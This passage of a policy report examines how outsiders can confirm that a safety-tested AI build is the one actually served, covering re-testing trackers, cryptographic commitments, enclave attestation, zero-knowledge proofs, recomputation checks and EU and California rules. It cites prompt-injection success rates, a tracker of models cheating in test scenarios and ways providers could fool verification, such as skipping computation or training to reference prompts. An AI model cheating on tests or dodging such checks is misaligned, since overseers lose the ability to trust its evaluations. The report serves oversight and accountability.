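| | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, up to 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

These results are useful even if nobody knows which build the developers tested. A company choosing an agent to read its email learns that one model followed hidden instructions about 40 times as often as another. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's Nemotron did worst on prompt injection.

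The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for chance to explain, but small gaps between models mean much less. Even a model that never cheated in 25 independently chosen scenarios could have a true cheating rate as high as 11%, so we can't conclude from the tracker that Astra cheats less than the Claude models.

A re-test result describes the public system on the day of the test and goes out of date with the next change. Outsiders normally can't switch off the safeguards or use a helpful-only build, so they can't repeat many of the dangerous-capability tests in a system card. Readers also can't use a tracker to check the developer's own figures unless it uses the same tasks and graders.

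Frequent re-testing is also expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Testers could spend less by running a cheap change detector and repeating the full tests when it detects a possible change. The 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, so alarms would be rare enough to follow up. Because the detectors probably miss changes to filters, testers would also need to send a small set of harmful requests on a fixed schedule.

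### Contract terms that restrict benchmarking

Outsiders who run these tests may break their contract with the provider. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers in their sample have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Only Cohere restricts it explicitly, prohibiting use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid certain uses of their models in connection with competing products, which might extend to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

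The count of six therefore includes one clear ban and five clauses of uncertain scope. Developers understandably want to stop rivals from using their models to build competing ones. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. But a researcher who can't predict how a company will interpret its terms may decide not to test, or not to publish.

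Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose, and notify the provider within a set period.

If a safe harbour required testers to give notice in advance, a provider could recognise their requests and treat them differently, so notice after the test would be safer. A strict ban on commercial purposes might exclude companies like Gray Swan, which does some of the most extensive public testing. Testers would still lack data unless the safe harbour also required providers to return log-probabilities or supply a reference sample from the tested build.

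## Can a developer prove which build was tested and is running?

A developer holds the weights, runs the tests and controls the servers, so it can supply evidence that outsiders can't get from a model's answers. It could publish an identifier for the tested build and later show that the same build is answering users' requests. Methods for doing this exist, but they differ greatly in cost and in whom outsiders still have to trust.

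### A commitment protocol

A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it. The simplest kind is a hash. A full protocol would have five steps.

| Step | What happens | What it shows | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commit | The developer publishes a dated hash of the weights and configuration before testing | The developer had fixed this build by that date | Anyone who later receives a hash to compare |
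| 2. Test | The test machine hashes the build it loads and runs the evaluation | The tested build matches the commitment | The tester, and anyone who trusts the machine |
| 3. Sign | The tester signs the score together with hashes of the build, tasks, harness and grader | The score belongs to this build and this test | Readers of the report |
| 4. Serve | The public endpoint sends evidence of the same hash with its answers | The tested build produced the answer | The user who received it |
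| 5. Update | The developer publishes a new hash and lists the tests it has repeated | Which results describe an older build | Anyone who compares the hashes |

Ordinary software is enough for steps 1, 3 and 5. Steps 2 and 4 are harder, because a developer could hash one file and load another. Attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation can each rule that out.

The developer has to publish a hash of the build before the test. Otherwise it could test five builds and publish a hash only for the one with the best score. Even with this rule, it could publish hashes for all five and report only one result, so the public log should list every test that starts as well as every result.

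### What a hash covers

Hashing only the weights would miss many of the changes that affect refusals, such as a new filter or system prompt. A developer could hash each component separately and then combine the results:

h = H(h_weights ‖ h_prompt ‖ h_filters ‖ h_software)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the values end to end. If the developer publishes the four component hashes as well as h, outsiders can see that a filter changed in June while the weights stayed the same. A system prompt is short enough that an outsider might guess its text and confirm the guess by hashing it. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing.

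Abraham and Bucknall regard Replicate's content hashes as evidence that a commercial service can use stable names. Users still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names, so the hashes cover the first step but not the fourth.

A hash also can't measure how similar two builds are, since one more step of training produces a completely different value. If a developer tested a near-final checkpoint, the hashes would show that the released build is different, but not whether the difference matters. This limit also applies to helpful-only builds, which never match the running build.

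### Attestation by protected hardware

Some processors can set up an enclave, a protected area whose memory is encrypted and closed even to the machine's owner. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a secret key that nobody can extract. An outsider can then check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with the published software's hash.

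*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a nearly complete protocol. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and data. The enclave then creates an encryption key and attests that the key is its own. The developer encrypts the weights with this key before sending them, and the auditor does the same with the test, so the developer can't train on the questions and the auditor can't copy the model. Inside the enclave, the software hashes the weights and the test, runs the test and releases a single overall score. A signed statement linking the hashes to the score goes into a public log.

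A second enclave serves the model and loads weights only if their hash matches the one in the log. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result. A user who receives a harmful answer could therefore prove to a regulator that the audited build produced it.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs, and tested a 4-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

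| | Enclave, 4 cores | CPU server, 4 cores | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 48 times as much per token as the GPU. (The figure of 21.7 in the paper's introduction compares the unprotected CPU server with the GPU.) Most of the extra cost came from working without a GPU, and the protection itself roughly doubled the price. The overhead is much smaller on GPUs with built-in protection. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on Nvidia's H100, where protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one. But Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that protected GPUs could not yet work together, which ruled out models too large for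 a single GPU.

To get around the size limits, the protocol lets an enclave certify that a quantised copy was made from a particular full model. The developer can then audit the copy and serve the full model, which reopens the gap the protocol was meant to close between the tested build and the running one. The certificate doesn't establish that the two models behave alike. In the prototype, their rates of toxic answers differed by only one answer in 500, but their accuracy differed by 7.5 points.

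Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer and in the physical security of the machine, which the party under suspicion may own and be able to open. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100's guarantee. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that outsiders can choose which to trust. But a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the weights or the test questions. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation does not protect against a provider who controls the entire attestation infrastructure.

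In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs outlined a related scheme, in which a security chip measures every stage of a server's start-up and the server receives decryption keys only if the measurements match. noze reports that they called it "just a sketch". Such a scheme could support the fourth step if outsiders could also see the measurements.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that somebody carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. For a language model, the statement is

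y = F(W, x, r), where W matches the public commitment C

Here y is the answer, F the model's computation, W the secret weights, x the prompt and r the random seed. The reader has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply zero-knowledge proofs to test results. The developer runs the model on every test item and produces a proof for each answer. A further proof can combine these so that the public sees only the final score and the hash of the weights. A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that weights with the same hash produced it. The largest language model they tried had 250,000 parameters, and the proof for a single token took 2,781 seconds. At that rate, a test with 400 one-token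 answers would have taken nearly 13 days.

Proofs have become much faster since then. The table also includes zkLLM, an academic system from 2024, and three systems from 2026: Anthropic's FlashProve, the one Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable*, and Song's FlashProve-Next, which is independent of Anthropic despite its name. The tests used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

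| System | Largest model with a reported time for a full proof | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 s per pass through the model | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
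| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | About 570 s per answer | Yes, though part of the argument for this is unfinished |

FlashProve therefore works at a scale close to that of large commercial models, although Llama 4 Maverick uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a server needs to process the same text. For Sable, the factor is 41 to 50.

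Such factors rule out proving every answer to every user, but a safety test has a limited number of answers. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving 400 answers of that length would cost about $26 and take one GPU ten hours. At FlashProve's speed, 400 texts of 1,024 tokens would take about an hour. Long agent tests would take much longer. A single attempt of 100 million tokens, the limit in UK AISI's cyber tests, would take FlashProve more than ten days on one GPU. FlashProve's 1,024-token windows are also far too short for such a task.

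Most of these proofs describe a slightly different model from the one ordinary servers run, because the proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic and ordinary servers use rounded decimals. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 picks the same top token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the top token differs at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If a developer proved a refusal rate on the whole-number version and served the ordinary one, it would have tested one build and run another. Solberg requires the server to run the whole-number version, which generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit format with 32 simultaneous requests.

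By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most probable continuation of a text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored answer, but applies a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random sampling that real services use.

Song's design avoids the whole-number version. The server runs as usual and stores its intermediate results, and the proof then checks a random selection of calculations within a tolerance for rounding. The commitment covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. Suppose a provider cheats on a share σ of the calculations and the proof checks k of them. The chance that the cheating goes unnoticed is

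(1 − σ)^k

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, the probability of cheating successfully in one attempt is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider who retried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹. But by default the proof accepts any skipped share below one half, so a provider could skip 49% of the work every time and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% would make proofs require about 6.6 times as much computation.

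Song estimates that proving one answer takes about 103 times as long as generating it, and so proposes proving at most 1% of answers. The first version also leaves out separate filter models, which often stop dangerous answers.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster check in which the provider commits to all the model's internal values and then reveals those along one path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. But each check covers only a small part of the computation and reveals the weights along that path.

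### Recomputation by a trusted party

Recomputation is far cheaper than a full proof if the developer lets some trusted party use the weights. The main method in *DiFR* requires the provider and the verifier to share the random seed. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model, which gives a score z_i to each possible next token i. Many servers sample by adding seeded random noise g_i, scaled by the temperature T, and picking the token with the highest total:

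v_i = z_i + T g_i

Since the verifier has the seed, it can calculate the same noise. If the provider's token is a and the verifier's top token is b, the discrepancy is

δ = v_b − v_a

If the tokens match, as they did for more than 98% of tokens from honest servers, δ is zero. Rounding differences mostly affect near-ties. If the two highest totals are 12.31 and 12.30, an honest provider may pick the second, giving a δ of only 0.01. A token whose total is 9.30 would give a δ of 3.01, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. The verifier caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with results from servers known to be honest.

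This method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Small changes are harder to detect if honest servers use different hardware. When honest runs of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model came from two types of GPU, the verifier had difficulty detecting that a provider had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

Checking answers also takes less computing time than generating them. The verifier can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, typically three to five times as fast as a server writes them, and it needs only a sample of answers. If 16% of answers came from another build, the share Anthropic misrouted in its worst hour in 2025, a random sample of 18 would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one of them. Each sampled answer must be long enough to judge, and the provider must not know in advance which ones the verifier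 will check.

A second method in *DiFR* needs only two tokens to recognise a 4-bit copy, because the provider also sends compressed summaries of the model's internal values. But this check shows only that the text and summaries are consistent with the model. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run that answer through the advertised model to produce valid summaries.

### On-site access, retained builds and embedded evaluators

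Few developers will give outsiders their weights, but they can let an evaluator work on their premises. The evaluator could watch staff hash the tested build, compare the hash with that of the file on the production servers, and recompute a sample of logged answers. The evaluator could also read the system prompts and filter settings, which several of the cryptographic systems leave out. The public would rely on the evaluator's competence, independence and freedom to report, and the check would cover only the servers the evaluator saw and the dates of the visit.

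In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. How much this helps identify builds depends on the terms. Evaluators would need access to deployment records as well as the models under test, and the right to publish a mismatch between the tested and running builds without the developer's consent. If they only receive a checkpoint to test, they will know no more about the running build than UK AISI or SecureBio did when they tested early versions from outside.

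Keeping tested builds would settle many disputes at little cost. In the example from the start, where the original test found a 5% failure rate and the outside group found 9%, an evaluator could run the outside group's prompts on the retained build with its harness and grader. A result near 9% would point to a difference in method. A result near 5% would suggest that the build or the served system had changed.

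Storage is manageable, since 400 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 800 gigabytes. The developer would also have to keep the filters, prompts and inference software. The developer can hold the only copy, provided that outsiders have the hash from the day of the test and can confirm that the file hasn't been replaced. Every retained copy is another target for thieves, and the theft of a helpful-only build would be especially dangerous. Developers could encrypt tested builds and restrict access to them, as OpenAI did with the prototype from the Hugging Face incident.

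### Secrecy, cost and speed

Developers want to keep weights, prompts and filter settings secret from competitors and from people looking for jailbreaks. Hashes pose little risk to that secrecy because they reveal only whether something has changed, but some proofs reveal more. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so he recommends the system for open-weight models. The proofs of South and colleagues hide the weights but reveal the general type of architecture. Song points out a subtler leak in systems that prove a whole-number version of the model. An honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof because that version disagrees with the original, and each failure discloses something about the hidden computation.

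Developers can argue that the money needed to prove which build was tested and is running would be better spent on better tests. South and colleagues themselves say that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Attestation also needs new hardware and a system for managing keys, a requirement that Ristea and Mavroudis consider its main limitation. But the cheapest parts of the protocol, publishing hashes and keeping the tested build, cost very little compared with the evaluations, so they don't compete with testing for money.

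The hardest objection to cryptographic proofs is that commitments are slow to compute, and each change to the weights requires a new one. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, a 400-billion-parameter model would take 14 to 16 hours. Ordinary hashes are much faster, and the commitment to the weights stays valid when only a filter or system prompt changes.

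Proofs don't have to delay an urgent repair. South and colleagues suggest that providers "predict, then prove", answering immediately and supplying the proof later. A developer could likewise release a fix at once under a new hash and state that it has not yet repeated the tests. Repeating them would still take days or weeks, so developers would often keep relying on results from earlier builds. But readers would know which build each result came from and that a different build was running.

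## What do laws and reporting standards require?

Neither the European Union nor California requires a developer to prove to the public that the build it tested is the build it runs. Both require new reports after some changes to a model, but the developer usually decides whether a change is large enough to require one. Voluntary standards give more detail on how to conduct a test.

### The rules in force in December 2026

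The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can meet the duties by following a voluntary code of practice, or show compliance in another way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers testing. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* covers general documentation, which developers of less powerful models must also provide.

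California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The resulting rewrite was broad, so the 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to the records developers must keep from January 2027.

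| Question | EU Safety and Security chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the report name the tested build? | It must describe the versions on sale and compare scores across versions, but needs no hash or fixed identifier | No, only the model and its release date |
| Must it record the test environment? | It must cover methods, tasks, scoring and the system prompt, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | No, large developers only summarise their risk assessments |
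| Which change requires a new report? | One that materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | One that produces a "substantially modified" version |
| Who may check? | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators whom the developer selects | The act requires no outside test, but large developers must state how far outsiders were involved |

Under the EU chapter, a developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. The report must explain how the safeguards and risks of each available version differ and include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks. A developer that tested both a near-final checkpoint and the released build would probably have to compare the two scores. But it could identify the checkpoint only as "near-final", because the reporting measures do not require an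 identifier that anyone could check.

The five random samples give the AI Office some evidence of how a test went. But if a model fails on 5% of requests, there is a 77% chance that five random answers include no failures (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 59 it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The reporting measures do not mention package versions, memory limits or network access, though a developer might include these when it describes how it ran the test.

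Only the developer and the regulator see most of this record. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers must keep their risk-management records for at least ten years, but they publish summaries of their Model Reports only when that would help reduce risks. The outside group that measured 9% where the developer had reported 5% might therefore never see the document that explains the gap.

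The chapter gives selected outsiders much better access. After release, developers must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only build. Developers may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing in good faith, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbour that Abraham and Bucknall want for benchmarking, but the developer chooses who gets access.

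A model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed qualifies for an exemption. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the exemption also lets developers skip the outside evaluations that the code otherwise requires, and developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator may skip them too. The exemption turns the developers' argument for relying on earlier builds into a legal rule, and both are weaker for refusals and scheming than for capabilities.

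### When is a change substantial?

The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This definition is mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines instead set a threshold based on computing power. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a developer if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

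Abraham and Bucknall object that this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and misses many changes to the served system. It is also a poor measure of changes in safety behaviour, because a developer can change what a model refuses with a tiny fraction of the computing power used in pre-training.

SB 53 requires a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act does not define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report. Ristea and Mavroudis slightly overstate the act when they summarise it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification, because large developers must justify changes to their frameworks, not to their models.

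This leaves plenty of room for disagreement. UK AISI's higher scores for the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview might lead someone to call it substantially modified, but a developer might disagree based on the amount of extra training.

The EU chapter's term, "materially", is no more precise, but the chapter ties it to the consequences of a change. Developers must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The European Commission's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer and serious incidents. Better test methods count too, so a report can go out of date without any change to the model. An improvement like the scaffold that more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's result on a programming test could make a report out of date in this way.

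Developers must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their case would no longer hold. This is probably the most useful part of the rule, because the AI Office can compare a later change with that list instead of arguing about what "material" means. For their most capable models, developers must update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the "similarly safe" exemption applies. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

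CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers these standards far stricter than current industry practice. But they cover only systemic risks, so a developer would probably not have to revise its Model Report if an update doubled the rate at which a model reproduced copyrighted text.

### A new filter on the same weights

Suppose a developer replaces the filter that screens biology questions without changing the weights. The build gives dangerous help with 20% of the harmful requests that reach it. The old filter stopped 95% of harmful requests, so 1% of all harmful requests succeeded. The new filter blocks fewer legitimate researchers but stops only 85% of harmful requests, so 3% succeed.

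Filters count as safety mitigations under the EU chapter, and developers must describe all their mitigations and the limits of each. If the developer had justified the release partly by a filter that stops at least 90% of harmful requests, it would have to update its Model Report. When "a deliberate change to a model" triggers the update, the developer must finish a new risk assessment before the change goes live. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time". Which deadline applies is less clear, because the developer could argue that it changed the filter and not the model.

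The chapter's recitals support the stricter reading. In them, signatories agree to take account of the software around a model and to interpret the rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Abraham and Bucknall write that current obligations apply mainly to the model, not the system around it. That is true of the computing threshold but less true of this chapter.

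In California, the developer would probably not have to publish a new transparency report, because that duty concerns modified models and a separate filter is not part of a model in the ordinary sense. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If the developer had committed in its framework to a filter of a certain strength, weakening the filter could break the law even if no report was due. New York's amended act takes a similar approach, so the answer there will probably be similar from January.

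If the new filter had instead stopped 99% of harmful requests, the overall success rate would have fallen to 0.2%. That would strengthen the developer's case that the model is safe, so the EU chapter would not require an update before release. OpenAI's improvements after UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 were changes of this kind.

### Reporting standards

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for reporting tests. Abraham and Bucknall mention STREAM, a capability evaluation standard that initially covered chemical and biological tests, and Audit Cards, which record an evaluation's context and methods. Both help readers judge a test, but even a perfectly completed form cannot show that the tested build is the one in service.

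Government institutes have written guidance for outside testers. The best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of such institutes, builds on NIST AI 800-2, the US standards agency's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. It covers choosing a test, designing the protocol and drawing out a model's full capabilities. In a related post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED advises evaluators to give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. When a model is hosted, evaluators who follow all this advice can still record only the identifiers that the developer supplies.

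Evaluators now have more to record. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. The record of an agent test also has to cover tools, files and time limits.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) sets out the company's own recommendations. Anthropic admits that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that the company advises developers to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Anthropic puts three other steps first: defining what the test should measure, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting statistical uncertainty.

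Some of Anthropic's other advice would make tests more realistic but harder to repeat. Business Standard says Anthropic has one AI model play the user throughout a conversation and fails the tested model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. The result then also depends on which build plays the user, since a newer one might press harder. Longer conversations also raise the failure rate. If each response has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, the failure rate is 2% in a one-turn test and 9.6% in a five-turn test.

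Anthropic also changed its own test environments after its agents reached real systems. It temporarily stopped many evaluations with internet access and began monitoring the remaining web-search tests in real time. Anyone comparing its results from before and after the change needs to know which tests had internet access.

Nobody seems to have measured how well developers follow these standards, but Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard covers some of the same practices. Of the nine companies, two flag safety-relevant changes in their changelogs, and two publish a list of which build each alias currently refers to. None ties its content policy to a particular version, so an outsider can't tell which policy applied to the tested build. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on a much wider range of topics, also found that disclosure after release was one of the weakest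 areas.

### Developers' own rules on testing again

The laws leave so much to the developer's judgement that company policy often decides whether a changed model is tested again. According to Abraham and Bucknall, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Cohere document that they substantially repeat their safety evaluations at major releases, while Mistral, DeepSeek and AI21 do not. DeepSeek's users can see from its change log when an old safety result may no longer apply, but they do not get a new one.

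A rule for major releases does not cover smaller updates, such as OpenAI's April 2025 change to GPT-4o, and it lets the developer decide whether a variant such as GPT-5.5 Pro needs its own tests.

Some companies have used numerical thresholds instead. In 2024, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as raw computing power. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their policies. These thresholds are easy to apply, but they measure how much work went into a model, not how its behaviour changed. Under Anthropic's rule, a model could have had five months of further training without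 a full assessment.

Developers can save resources by running quick tests often and long ones rarely. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework combines automated evaluations with deeper expert assessments. The EU chapter similarly requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points the developer sets in advance. It also lets developers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

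Developers have also begun to let outsiders check more of this work. Anthropic announced in October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are working with Anthropic as evaluators too. Anthropic says it can't publish all the relevant information itself, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. If METR's access includes deployment records, its staff could compare the tested build with the running one. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary.

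Brundage and colleagues proposed a more systematic version in 2026, with assurance levels ranging from a single audit over a limited period to continuous verification. A single audit would have the same weakness as a system card, because the developer could change the system the next day.

### Three triggers for disclosure or re-testing

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace terms like "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

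| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score or refusal rate moves past a threshold, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The developer changes a system prompt, filter, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Disclose the change in a log within a fixed period |

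The new biology filter would set off the component trigger whether it was stricter or looser than the old one. If it also moved the refusal rate past the threshold, the developer would have to repeat the full evaluation. These triggers are clearer than the EU chapter or SB 53 because nobody has to decide whether a filter is part of the model.

The paper does not propose thresholds, and choosing them would be difficult. With 400 prompts per test and a three-point threshold, a developer that tested 50 harmless changes a year would get two or three false alarms, each leading to a full evaluation. A one-point threshold would need thousands of prompts per test.

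Small changes can also add up. If five updates each raised the failure rate by one percentage point, the rate would rise by five points in total, but no update would cross a three-point threshold when compared with the build before it. Regulators could catch such increases by requiring developers to compare each new build with the last one that had a full evaluation.

Abraham and Bucknall accept that developers could game the thresholds by training a model to do well on the reference prompts while its behaviour elsewhere got worse. Secret or changing prompts would only partly solve this problem. The component trigger is harder to game because it doesn't depend on a score. But outsiders usually can't see whether a developer has changed a filter, so without attestation or an inspector on site they would have to trust the log.

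They also expect developers to resist the extra compliance costs, greater exposure to audits and loss of flexibility. In reply, they point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. The comparison shows that such rules are workable, but those industries rarely change a product several times in one week, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

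A better objection from developers, which the paper does not discuss, is that reporting duties could delay urgent safety fixes. If OpenAI had needed a full evaluation before its emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt, users would have kept the faulty version for longer. The component trigger avoids this problem because a developer can log a change after making it. The capability trigger could cause such a delay, since a good fix may well move a refusal rate past the threshold. Under the EU chapter, the AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith submit its report up to 15 business days late, but this extension does not postpone the risk assessment.

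Exempting safety fixes altogether would be a mistake, because a fix can have side effects, as Grok 4.20's mixed results on misuse suggest. A better rule would let the developer release an urgent fix at once if it logs the change and runs a short automated test the same day. The full evaluation could follow by a fixed deadline, and until then readers could see from the log that the published results describe the earlier system.
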